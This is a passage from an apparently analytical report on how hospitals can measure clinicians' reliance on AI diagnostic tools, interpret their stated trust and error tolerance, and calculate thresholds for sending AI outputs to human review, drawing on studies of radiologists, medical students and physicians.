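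The largest difference may be that almost everyone in the first experiment was worse at the task than the tool, while radiologists often are not. By the formula for disagreements, a radiologist who is right on 97% of films should expect a 95% accurate tool to be right in only 37% of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. Raising the announced figure from 60% to 95% should then not change which answer the radiologist chooses, unless one kind of error is much worse than the other. The speed-dating participants got fewer answers right because their reliance changed little with the announced figure, but the same response would be good judgement in this radiologist. To interpret how clinicians respond to an announced figure, a hospital therefore needs to know how accurate they are without the tool.

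## Whether stated judgements predict what clinicians do

Measuring reliance takes an experiment or good computer logs. It is much easier to ask reviewers how far they would rely on a tool and accept their answers. Whether those answers predict their behaviour depends a great deal on what they are asked and when.

### Trust reported afterwards

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 lay people to assess eight factual claims with the help of an AI system. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system called each claim true or false and was wrong on half of them. Participants could use its prediction or choose to do more research, which resembles a hospital's choice between acting on an output and sending it to a reviewer. They used 73% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones.

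At the end, participants rated ten statements about the system, such as "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me". These ratings added up to a trust score between 10 and 50. People with higher scores tended to have used more of the predictions, with a correlation of 0.425. In a random pair of participants, the one with the higher trust score would have used more predictions about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

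The paper also gives the correlation within each of its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none. They are −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, so the more trusting people in every group apparently used the system less. A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign to the correlation in every group only when the groups differ greatly. These groups were similar, with average trust scores between 32.0 and 33.9 and use of between 52% and 58% of the predictions. By a calculation from the published figures, differences this small contribute only about 1% of the pooled relationship. If the pooled figure is right, the correlations within the groups should average about 0.42.

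Neither of the two obvious coding mistakes seems to explain the correlations. Two of the ten statements are worded negatively, so an analyst has to reverse those ratings before adding up all ten. Forgetting to do so would weaken the correlation but probably not make it negative. Counting "do more research" as agreement would reverse the signs within the groups, but the corrected figures would average 0.29, which is still too low.

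The three puzzling group correlations average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation the paper reports between trust and how often people said they had used the underlying evidence. The group correlations are most likely for use of evidence and mislabelled, though only the raw data could confirm this. The pooled figure of 0.425 is safer to use because it matches the paper's regression results.

Even so, 0.425 is not evidence that trust predicts reliance, because participants gave their ratings after making all eight decisions. To be consistent, someone who had just used most of the system's predictions might say they trusted it.

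### Trust reported before each decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust before the behaviour it might predict, which is the right order for testing prediction. They recruited 20 doctors online to diagnose invented patients, choosing among four conditions for each. The doctors gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each doctor did this 30 times, so the researchers could compare each trust rating with what the doctor did on the next case. Two groups of 30 graduates did the same with science questions.

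Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by the trust rating given before each one, then correlated the ratings with each group's average switch fraction. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, but it isn't directly comparable with 0.425 because averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

The doctors' results show how much averaging can raise a correlation. They accepted 32% of correct AI diagnoses when their trust was low and 60% otherwise. If trust was low in half the decisions, the correlation between trust and acceptance across individual decisions would be only 0.28. The correlation between the two averages would be 1, because a straight line always fits two points.

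Doctors who report higher trust are therefore more likely to accept an AI's output, but a hospital can't predict from a trust rating what a doctor will do with a given output. The difference can still matter, because the doctors accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses 26% of the time at high trust and 8% at lower trust.

It is less clear that trust caused the difference. The analysis pools everyone's decisions, so the difference may partly arise because trusting doctors switch more often than sceptical ones, rather than because individual doctors switch more as their trust rises. Doctors who knew the subject well might also have trusted the AI less and had better reasons for rejecting it.

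Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether trust ratings could be put to use. In some groups, the AI gave reasons for its answer only when the person's trust was below 5. This cut rejections of right answers at low trust by 13% to 31%. In other groups, the AI gave reasons it might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8. This cut acceptance of wrong answers at high trust by 10% to 23%. Giving doctors supporting reasons on every case made their decisions less accurate. A trust rating can therefore help decide when a reviewer needs a second look, even if it poorly predicts any single decision.

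The researchers also tried to infer people's trust from how they had used the AI, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of low or high trust. A hospital that has measured only trust or only use can't work out the other from it.

These doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every case. Hospital reviewers often don't, so their trust ratings may reflect the tool's recent performance much less closely.

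### Expected learning and implied accuracy

A hospital might do better to ask reviewers to forecast how the tool will affect them. Khanna and colleagues did something close to this with their 257 medical students, who each worked through 15 cases. The students had scored 61.7% on a similar test without help, while GPT-4o had scored 73.4% on the whole question bank. The students' answers determined their own pay and a donation to patients with motor neurone disease.

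Before seeing the advice, students predicted how certain they would be afterwards. The measure of certainty was the sum of their squared probabilities, which is 0.2 for an even split among the five drugs and 1 for complete certainty. Expected learning is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that a student expects the advice to cover:

expected learning = (expected certainty − first certainty) / (1 − first certainty)

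A student who starts with an even split and expects to finish with 80% on one drug and 20% on another has an expected certainty of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their expected learning is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.6.

The averages for expected learning, and for the accuracy implied by how far students then changed their minds, were:

| | Expected learning | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, no explanation | 0.782 | 83.9% |
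| Advice right, with explanation | 0.815 | 88.2% |
| Advice wrong, no explanation | 0.746 | 75.8% |
| Advice wrong, with explanation | 0.773 | 79.2% |

Students treated the tool as more accurate than its actual 73% even without explanations, although Khanna and colleagues emphasise the effect of explanations. Averaged over right and wrong advice, implied accuracy was about 82% without explanations and 86% with them, so roughly two-thirds of the excess was present without explanations.

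The two columns look alike, but they are on different scales. For a student who starts with an even split and believes that the tool has accuracy μ, Bayes' rule gives

expected learning = ((μ − 0.2)/0.8)²

At the tool's true accuracy, this is 0.45. An answer of 0.78 would make sense only if the tool were about 91% accurate. A student who already leaned towards one drug should usually have expected less. For example, a student who started with 60% on one drug and 10% on each of the others should have said 0.38. The students' advance answers therefore overstated the tool's value even more than their behaviour did.

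The students' answers may have been much better forecasts of their own certainty. Their final certainty was high, averaging 0.88 without explanations and 0.91 with them. They could have correctly predicted how the advice would affect them while misjudging how much it should.

For a hospital, it matters more whether expectations change when behaviour does. The students saw either a single recommendation or the tool's top two choices with probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". Adding explanations had these effects:

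| | Change in expected learning | Change in implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation, right | +0.029 | +4.3 points |
| Single recommendation, wrong | +0.029 | −1.4 points |
| Probabilities, right | +0.037 | +4.2 points |
| Probabilities, wrong | +0.024 | +8.0 points |

The students' expectations rose by about the same small amount in every row, so they did not predict that behaviour would change most in the last row, where the advice was wrong. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because the difference between the two formats when the advice was wrong is only marginally significant, and the paper counts 128 more decisions as following wrong advice in its analysis by format than in its main analysis.

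The harm was greatest among students who had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. They finished with an average of 36% on the right drug without an explanation and 21% with one. Asking them how sure they were would not have helped much in finding these mistakes, because with explanations, final certainty averaged 0.89 after wrong advice and 0.92 after right advice.

Khanna and colleagues report these results as group averages. They don't report whether the students who expected to learn most also changed their minds most. A hospital would need to know this before using stated judgements to decide which reviewers need closer supervision.

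### Rating the advice

Another approach is to ask clinicians how good a tool's advice is. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, then rated the advice and made their own diagnoses. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

Radiologists rated advice lower when it carried the AI label, but physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. The radiologists' diagnoses showed no sign that they were better protected against an AI's mistakes than against a colleague's, although a hospital might have expected this from their ratings alone.

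Some studies that claim to measure behaviour measure another opinion instead. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed AI answers to 315 cases. They judged the reasoning of a model that could use tools such as literature search, then ranked its final answer against those of two other models according to whose decisions they would be willing to adopt. The paper calls this ranking "behavioral trust" and reports a correlation of 0.608 between it and approval of the reasoning. But the physicians made no decisions about patients and had no initial answer of their own to revise. The correlation shows that physicians who liked a model's reasoning also tended to say they would use its answer.

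The rankings contain some information about accuracy. The physicians ranked the tool-using model first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues count these 49 cases as over-reliance. But one of the three models had to come first even if all three were wrong, so a first place doesn't mean that the physician would have acted on the answer. The paper also counts a correct answer in second place as "AI aversion", although the physician may have preferred another correct answer.

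### Why students over-weighted AI advice and radiologists under-weighted it

Khanna and colleagues' students gave the tool too much weight, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so.

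Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent of that information, although the AI's predictions and the radiologist's reading were based on the same film and would often have reflected the same features.

These errors push in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 6, the radiologist should move to 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by √6 instead and moves to 79%. But if much of the AI's evidence repeats what the radiologist has already seen, the prediction might justify only doubling the odds, to 75%, and 79% would be too high rather than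 too low.

Implied accuracy uses the first standard, so it may understate how much the students over-weighted the advice. The choice of standard cannot explain why the radiologists changed their judgements less than they should have, so some other difference between the experiments must matter.

Explanations are one candidate, because the radiologists saw predictions without written reasons. But the students over-weighted the advice without explanations too. The format of the advice seems to matter more. Averaging over right and wrong advice in the paper's analysis by format gives these implied accuracies:

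| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 88% | 90% |
| Top two choices with probabilities | 76% | 81% |

The radiologists' AI also gave probabilities without explanations. Students who received advice in that form treated the tool as 76% accurate, close to the true figure. Replacing the probabilities with a single recommendation raised this implied accuracy by 12 points, while adding an explanation to them raised it by 5. It is unsurprising that students were more cautious when shown probabilities, since a printed "70%" gives them an accuracy figure for that case. Format could therefore explain why the students over-weighted the advice so much, but not why the radiologists under-weighted it.

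The students' limited knowledge of the tool's accuracy may explain more of their behaviour. Their instructions said only that it was more than 70% accurate. A student who thought every value from 70% to 100% was equally likely would have expected 85%. By that standard, students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation gave it only about 3 points too much weight, and those who saw probabilities gave the tool too little. The students were due to learn the right answer at the end of each case, but they could not have estimated the tool's accuracy precisely from 15 cases with about four errors.

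Expertise is the most natural explanation and the hardest to test with these experiments. The students were worse at the task than the tool, so they had good reason to defer to it. Specialists have more reason to prefer their own judgement, and may do so too often. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the doctors alone were right 74% of the time and the AI 71%. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the AI would have been right in only about 41% of disagreements and the doctor in 48%. A doctor who rejected many correct AI diagnoses could therefore have been behaving sensibly, at least on cases where the AI's stated confidence was low.

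Khanna and colleagues' results by ability don't settle the question. Without explanations, the more competent students still gave the right drug a probability of 18% to 22% after wrong advice, while the less competent gave it 9% to 11%. But the more competent students started with a higher probability on the right drug, so they could have finished higher even if both groups gave the advice the same weight. A better test would give students and specialists the same cases, advice and accuracy figure, and compare how far each group moved from similar starting points.

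Until someone runs such a test, a hospital can't assume its reviewers will err in the direction either experiment found. Even within one department, a radiologist who sees probabilities may rely too little on a tool, and a junior doctor who sees a single confident recommendation may rely on it too much.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to have the radiologist read it with the AI's help. A reviewer who must look at a film might therefore do better to read it before seeing the tool's result.

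### What to use a reliance judgement for

A hospital shouldn't use a trust score to estimate how many wrong outputs its reviewers will catch. The students expected to learn almost as much from advice that turned out to be wrong as from correct advice. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study rated AI advice as worse and were still misled by it. The hospital has to estimate the detection rate from reviewers' decisions on outputs that someone has independently checked.

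Stated trust is more useful for choosing which decisions to check again. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with 200 wrong outputs, 100 of them when their trust is high, and then behave like Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors. They would end up accepting 26 wrong outputs at high trust and 8 at lower trust. A second reader who checked only the high-trust decisions would see 26 of the 34 mistakes (76%) for half the work. That estimate comes from 20 doctors and invented patients, so the saving in a real department could be much smaller. Reviewers might also start to report lower trust if they learned that a high rating brought a second reader.

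Reliance judgements can also show why reviewers behave as they do. If radiologists say they distrust a tool but adopt most of its suggestions, they may be short of time or unaware of how much the tool affects them. The logs would record only that they adopted the suggestions. Asking reviewers might also reveal that two people with the same switch fraction have different reasons for switching, one of which the department could address.

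Most of these experiments asked about trust, the quality of advice or willingness to adopt it, and none asked clinicians to forecast how often they would follow the tool. Khanna and colleagues came closest, but they asked about future certainty. A more direct question would be, "Of the next 100 films on which you and the tool disagree, on how many will you change your answer to the tool's?" The reviewer's answer has the same units as the switch fraction, so a department that records first and final answers could check it within months. Asking separately about films the tool marks as normal and films it flags would help, since a reviewer may readily accept an extra flag but be reluctant to withdraw one of their own.

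## How many errors clinicians say they would accept

Hospitals also ask clinicians what error rate they would accept from a tool. This error tolerance is a value judgement, in which clinicians weigh, for example, missed cancers against waiting lists. A percentage alone doesn't show how they weighed these or which errors they counted.

Suppose the radiologists in the chest X-ray department say they would accept an error rate of 2%. Whether the tool that Frimley tested meets this limit depends on what they meant:

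| Possible meaning | Frimley result | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, out of all films | 114 of 522 (22%) | No |
| Missed abnormal films, out of all abnormal films | 2 of 64 (3%) | No |
| Missed abnormal films, out of films the tool called normal | 2 of 348 (0.6%) | Yes |
| Missed abnormal films, out of all films | 2 of 522 (0.4%) | Yes |

The first meaning also treats all errors alike. Of the tool's 114 errors, 112 were false alarms, which a reviewer could dismiss in about 45 seconds each, and one was a missed cancer. Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on the alternative to the tool. Missing 3% of abnormal films might be unacceptable in a department where a radiologist could read every film the same day, but acceptable in one where patients wait a month.

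### A stricter limit for AI than for people

The Copenhagen staff, whose average limit for AI was 6.8%, answered a bare question of this kind. At a morning conference in February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues used a phone polling app to ask them how often the people who read knee X-rays for osteoarthritis could be allowed to get one wrong. They then put the same question about AI models. The average limit for people was higher, at 11.3%.

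The error rate clinicians said they would accept from people was close to human readers' measured rate on knee films, but the rate they would accept from AI was about half the tool's measured rate. A department that applied both limits would reject a tool that misread 9% of films and keep human readers who misread 11%, making about 20 more errors per 1,000 films than if it used the tool.

Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff may mistrust AI, or may forgive colleagues more easily because they know and like them. They also point out that most approved tools are "locked", so a tool always gives the same reading of the same film. This is a better reason for strictness, because a locked tool will repeat a mistake that a colleague could learn from.

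The poll is weak evidence that clinicians in general hold AI to a stricter standard than people. The audience included secretaries and administrative staff, and the organisers did not record who gave which answer. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have affected their answers about AI. Forty-five people answered both questions, but the analysis left out one who would have accepted error rates of 30% for people and 80% for AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, and the gap could then plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07, calculated from the published figures). The 80% answer may well have been a misunderstanding, but the result shouldn't depend on whether one person is included.

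One way to improve the question is to ask clinicians to judge the AI system against whoever would otherwise do the work. Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, asked German surgeons how an AI system's errors should compare with those of specialists with different amounts of experience. For a system that screens for disease, 45% of the 148 who answered wanted it to do at least as well as a specialist with more than 15 years' experience. For a system that makes treatment decisions, 64% wanted this. The surgeons' limits therefore depended on the use, which a single error rate for "AI" would have hidden. To turn these answers into an error rate, a hospital would still have to find out how often such specialists err.

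### Limits that leave out the trade-off

Expert groups sometimes set limits by agreement. In colon capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and software can search the film for growths called polyps. Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, propose that this software have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%, and ideally 95%, for cancers and for polyps of 6 mm or more. They also propose that it raise no more false alarms than experienced readers, and ideally fewer than five per examination.

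The task force included clinicians, technical experts, patient representatives and an ethicist. They voted in up to three Delphi rounds, and a statement needed more than 80% agreement to pass. The statement on detecting polyps passed in the first round with 83.3%. Evidence specific to capsule endoscopy was scarce, so the group drew on both standards for ordinary colonoscopy and its own judgement. Triantafyllou and colleagues stress that the values are research benchmarks, not requirements for clinical use.

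The minimum is demanding. One meta-analysis that they cite put the sensitivity of capsule endoscopy itself at 68% for significant findings, which it defined as polyps of at least 6 mm or three or more lesions. (Other reviews found 84% to 94% for polyps of at least 10 mm.)

Separate limits for sensitivity and specificity are an improvement on a single error rate, but they don't say how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a polyp of 6 mm or more, and every false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy:

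| | Patients with missed polyps | Unnecessary colonoscopies |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A: sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 10 | 90 |
| Tool B: sensitivity 97%, specificity 88% | 3 | 108 |

Only tool A meets the minimum. But tool B finds polyps in seven more patients, though it requires 18 more colonoscopies, and many clinicians would surely prefer B.

Clinicians may also set limits that conflict. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) about acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that includes heart attacks. Most (82%) thought that GPs miss between 0.5% and 5.0% of cases. About 70% would accept a miss rate between 0.1% and 1.0% for patients without typical symptoms. Three-quarters would accept at most 50 unnecessary hospital referrals for each real case.

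Harskamp and colleagues conclude that GPs cannot meet both limits by clinical judgement alone. To miss fewer than 1% of cases, they would have to refer virtually everyone with chest pain. If they made only 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case, they would miss 1% to 5%.

Whether the limits conflict depends on how common the syndrome is. Harskamp and colleagues put it at about 5% of patients with sudden chest pain. At that rate, referring all of 1,000 patients would mean 950 unnecessary referrals for 50 real cases, or 19 unnecessary referrals per case, well within a limit of 50. The limit would matter only if fewer than about 2% of patients had the syndrome, which might be true of patients without typical symptoms.

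The GPs' percentages are also hard to interpret. A GP who accepts a 1% miss rate might mean 1% of patients with the syndrome or 1% of all patients with chest pain. If 5% of patients with chest pain have the syndrome, a GP who means the second would accept missing one in five of those who have it.

### Five ways to set one threshold

The most detailed comparison of stated tolerance with other ways of setting a threshold concerns blood clots. Hospital patients can develop venous thromboembolism, a clot in a vein that may travel to the lungs. Heparin injections prevent some clots but cause some bleeding, so guidelines recommend them only for patients at "high risk", without specifying a probability. Choosing which patients to treat resembles choosing which AI outputs to review, because in both cases the hospital must decide how likely a bad outcome has to be before a precaution is worthwhile.

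In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) worked out a threshold in five ways. They surveyed 214 physicians at Cleveland Clinic hospitals and used a prediction model to estimate clot risk for 41,036 patients.

1. **Decision analysis** weighed the clots that heparin prevents against its harms and costs. Heparin did more good than harm when the risk of a clot was at least 0.3%. It was also worth the money, at $100,000 per year of healthy life gained, when the risk was at least 1.0%.
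2. **A statistical rule** picked the cut-off that gave the prediction model the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which was 0.52%.
3. **An existing points score** counts patients with four or more points as high-risk. The median patient with exactly four points had a predicted risk of 0.52%.
4. **A survey** asked physicians what probability of a clot they would consider high-risk. The median answer was 5%. It also asked for the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot, and the median answer was 50.
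5. **Prescribing records** showed the predicted risk at which half the patients received preventive treatment, which was 0.55%.

The physicians' stated threshold was therefore about nine times the one their prescribing implied. If they had followed their stated threshold, fewer than 0.5% of patients would have qualified for treatment. They treated 48% of patients when they used a risk calculator built into the hospital's records, and 76% when they didn't.

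Turning the answer of 50 patients into a threshold takes one step. If the drug prevents 37% of clots, then treating N patients who each have a risk p prevents 0.37 × N × p clots. This equals one clot when

p = 1/(N × 0.37) = 1/(50 × 0.37) = 5.4%

Mittman and colleagues write in their methods section that they multiplied 1/50 by 37%, which would give 0.74%. The 5.4% in their results comes from dividing 1/50 by 37%, which is correct. Anyone who followed the method as written would wrongly conclude that what physicians say they would accept nearly matches what they do.

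The journal version, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, changes the instruction to division but also raises the drug's efficacy to 46%. Together these give 4.3%, yet the paper still reports 5.4%. It uses the same survey but an earlier group of 47,889 patients and a newer version of the prediction model, and several thresholds moved:

| Method | 2024 threshold (patients above it) | 2026 threshold (patients above it) |
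|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% (75%) | 0.3% (100%) |
| Decision analysis, with cost | 1.0% (7%) | 1.0% (30%) |
| Statistical rule | 0.52% (31%) | 0.9% (35%) |
| Points score | 0.52% (31%) | 1.5% (19%) |
| Survey, number of patients treated | 5.4% (under 0.5%) | 5.4% (3%) |
| Prescribing | 0.55% (29%) | 1.25% (26%) |

Three methods agreed closely on a threshold of about 0.5% in 2024, but the same methods gave 0.9% to 1.5% two years later, so the earlier agreement may have been partly luck. The points-score figure also changed because the later paper used the clots that patients actually had instead of their predicted risk. The survey figure was far above the others in both versions. The later paper projected that a threshold of 5.4% instead of 1.0% would lead to about two more clots per 1,000 patients and only 0.4 fewer major bleeds.

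### Why the answers and the prescriptions differed

The physicians may have misunderstood how small the risks are. Mittman and colleagues suggest that some treat risk as a category, so that any patient with a risk factor is "high-risk" whatever their numerical risk. But the survey and the prescribing records are both imperfect measures of how much risk the physicians would accept.

Physicians answered the first survey question on a slider that ran from 0% to 10%, and their median answer was 5%, the midpoint. Someone with no firm opinion might well choose the middle, and a slider that ended at 2% might have produced a much lower figure. The question also asked what they would "consider high-risk", not when they would prescribe. A physician could reasonably call 5% high and still treat a patient whose risk was 1%.

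Prescribing also reflects influences other than physicians' values. The risk calculator labelled patients as high-risk at 0.75%, so physicians who used it were partly following the software. According to Mittman and colleagues, the 76% treatment rate among patients whose physicians did not use the calculator would imply a threshold slightly below 0.3%. Hospitals had also spent decades encouraging preventive treatment, so physicians may have prescribed it from habit.

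The later figure of 1.25% is also hard to reconcile with the treatment rate. Only 26% of patients were above that risk, but 61% received treatment. If physicians treated half the patients at 1.25% and a smaller share of those at lower risk, they could have reached 61% only by treating nearly everyone above 1.25% and nearly half of everyone below it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, which cannot jump from nearly half to nearly everyone at a single risk level.

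General questionnaires about risk don't predict behaviour well either. In *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts with how often they admitted patients to hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Clinicians who described themselves as more willing to take risks admitted slightly fewer patients, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Scores for fear of malpractice claims and stress from uncertainty were not significantly associated with admission rates. A hospital could not use such a questionnaire to work out how many errors its reviewers would tolerate in practice.

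### Asking for a harm ratio

A hospital could ask clinicians for a harm ratio instead of an error rate. They would compare the two kinds of error directly by saying how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed error. Their answer doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy or how common the disease is, so the hospital can reuse it after changing tools if the harms stay the same. The GPs' limits might be impossible to meet, but a simple formula can turn any harm ratio into a threshold.

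A harm ratio also settles the choice between the two capsule tools. Tool B misses seven fewer polyps but requires 18 more colonoscopies. For someone who thinks a missed polyp is as bad as ten unnecessary colonoscopies, seven misses are as bad as 70 unnecessary colonoscopies, so tool B is clearly better.

However, the second Cleveland question was already close to this, and it worked no better than the first. The two medians were similar, but the correlation between individual physicians' thresholds was −0.05, so a physician's answer to one question did not help predict their answer to the other. The answers were also far from practice, where a threshold of 0.55% means treating about 490 patients to prevent one clot, roughly ten times the 50 that the median physician said they would accept.

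The correlation may exaggerate the problem. Answers to the second question ranged from 1 to 1,000 patients, and an answer of 1 converts to an impossible threshold of 270%. A few such answers can distort an ordinary correlation. The researchers excluded two answers (2,000 and 1,000,000) as outliers, but these convert to thresholds near zero and would have had little influence. Comparing the rank order of the answers would have been a fairer test. The Dutch GPs were also more consistent, since those who accepted a greater risk of missing a case tended to accept fewer unnecessary referrals.

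Even so, the middle half of the Cleveland physicians gave answers between 20 and 100, a fivefold range. This spread is probably due partly to real disagreement and partly to confusion about the question, which included nothing about bleeding or how well the drug works.

It was also unclear whether physicians should consider the average patient treated or the last one added. In the journal version's projections, a threshold of 1.0% means treating an average of 140 patients for each clot or major bleed avoided, but lowering the threshold from 1.25% to 1.0% means treating 365 more patients for each additional one avoided. A physician whose limit is 200 might accept the 1.0% threshold overall but reject lowering it from 1.25%. The choice of threshold should depend on the patients added by lowering it, since those well above it would be treated anyway.

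A hospital can avoid this confusion by asking about a specific change. Lowering the Frimley tool's cut-off to 0.15, for example, would have added 54 needless reviews, or about 40 minutes of a radiologist's time, for each extra abnormal film that reached a reviewer. The organisers could ask whether finding one more abnormal film is worth 40 minutes, then repeat the question with 20 minutes or two hours. They should name the abnormality, since finding a cancer is worth more time than finding something harmless.

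Another approach is to state the risk and ask for a decision. Daymont, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Variability of physicians’ thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache*, asked Canadian specialists whether a guideline should recommend a brain scan for children at six levels of risk of a treatable problem:

| Risk | 50% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
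| Specialists recommending a scan | 100% | 99% | 93% | 54% | 25% | 4% |

Nobody recommended a scan at one risk and rejected it at a higher one. Such consistency is easy with all the levels in view, but it is still an advantage over asking people to name a number unprompted. For an AI tool, the organisers could ask whether a film should go to a reviewer if the tool misreads one in 25 similar films, then one in 100, then one in 250. The person's threshold is the point where they stop saying yes.

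Clinicians would still disagree about values if the questions were better. At a risk of 1%, 39% of community paediatricians recommended a scan, compared with 67% of the other specialists, so the guideline could depend on who sat on the committee. Pressure to agree might also favour scanning, because only 33% of those who wanted to scan at that risk would change their recommendation to reach a consensus, compared with 58% of those who didn't. This is another reason to collect individual answers before any discussion. A hospital should also ask patients, because they bear the harm of a missed cancer or a long wait and their values count as much as a radiologist's.

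## Calculating a review threshold from elicited quantities

A hospital that knows how often a tool is right, and how bad its errors are, can calculate which outputs to review. Chow (1957) did this kind of calculation for machines that read characters, giving weights to errors, correct answers and rejections, in which the machine gives no answer. Sending an output to a reviewer is a rejection in this sense. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presents the best rule for deciding when to reject.

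### If the reviewer is always right

Let p be the probability that an output is correct, L the harm of releasing a wrong one, and c the cost of a review. Releasing the output unread has an expected harm of (1 − p)L. Reviewing it costs c, and a perfect reviewer leaves no errors behind. Review is therefore better when c is less than (1 − p)L, or

p < 1 − c/L

This is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states with the harm of an error set to 1. If c = 2 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.98, so the hospital reviews any output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

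Only the ratio of c to L matters, so any unit will do. If 2 units stand for the 45 seconds a radiologist needs to review a film, 100 units are 37.5 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses minutes directly. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up 10 hours, so full checking saves time when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27/600).

Doctors may know the same idea as the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer devised in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write it as

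threshold probability of disease = 1/(r + 1)

where r is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. To apply this to AI, we can treat a wrong output as the disease and review as the treatment. Failing to review a wrong output costs L − c = 98 more than reviewing it, and reviewing a right one wastes c = 2. That makes r = 49 and the threshold 1/50, or a 2% chance of error, as before.

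An expert's probability estimate only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A hospital with a threshold of 0.98 needs experts who can tell 0.97 from 0.99, but it doesn't have to resolve a disagreement between 0.90 and 0.95.

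### If the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some wrong outputs and spoil some right ones. Call the detection rate d, the probability of spoiling a right output f, and the harm of doing so M. The expected harm with review is now

c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfM

The second term covers errors that the reviewer misses and the third covers errors that the reviewer introduces. Review is better when this total is less than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

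p < (dL − c)/(dL + fM)

With L = M = 100 and c = 2, the thresholds are:

| Reviewer | d | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 98/100 = 0.98 |
| Stronger | 0.8 | 0.03 | 78/83 = 0.940 |
| Weaker | 0.5 | 0.03 | 48/53 = 0.906 |

A worse reviewer should therefore see fewer outputs. Suppose a tool is right 92% of the time. For every 1,000 outputs:

| | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Harm from errors | Cost of review | Total |
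|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Stronger reviewer | 16 | 27.6 | 4,360 | 2,000 | 6,360 |
| Weaker reviewer | 40 | 27.6 | 6,760 | 2,000 | 8,760 |

The weaker reviewer does reduce the number of errors, from 80 to about 68, but not by enough to justify the time.

Some recent work still assumes a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does so to keep the analysis simple. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that this assumption can lower accuracy. Their tool predicted whether a river would be too warm for salmon and was right on 92.7% of days. A policy designed for a perfect reviewer sent 44% of days to review. When the simulated reviewer was right only 90% of the time, final accuracy fell to 91.3%, which is lower than the tool achieved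 without review. A reviewer improves accuracy only by being right more often than the tool on the cases reviewed, and the tool was right on about 93% of those.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler formula, in which review is worthwhile when p < 1 − e − c/L and e is the chance that an output is still wrong after review. A hospital could use it without knowing d and f separately. But e depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. Our stronger reviewer leaves 4.4% of outputs wrong when the tool is 92% accurate and 3.2% when it is 99% accurate, so a value of e measured with one tool doesn't apply to another.

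### Separate thresholds for "normal" and "abnormal"

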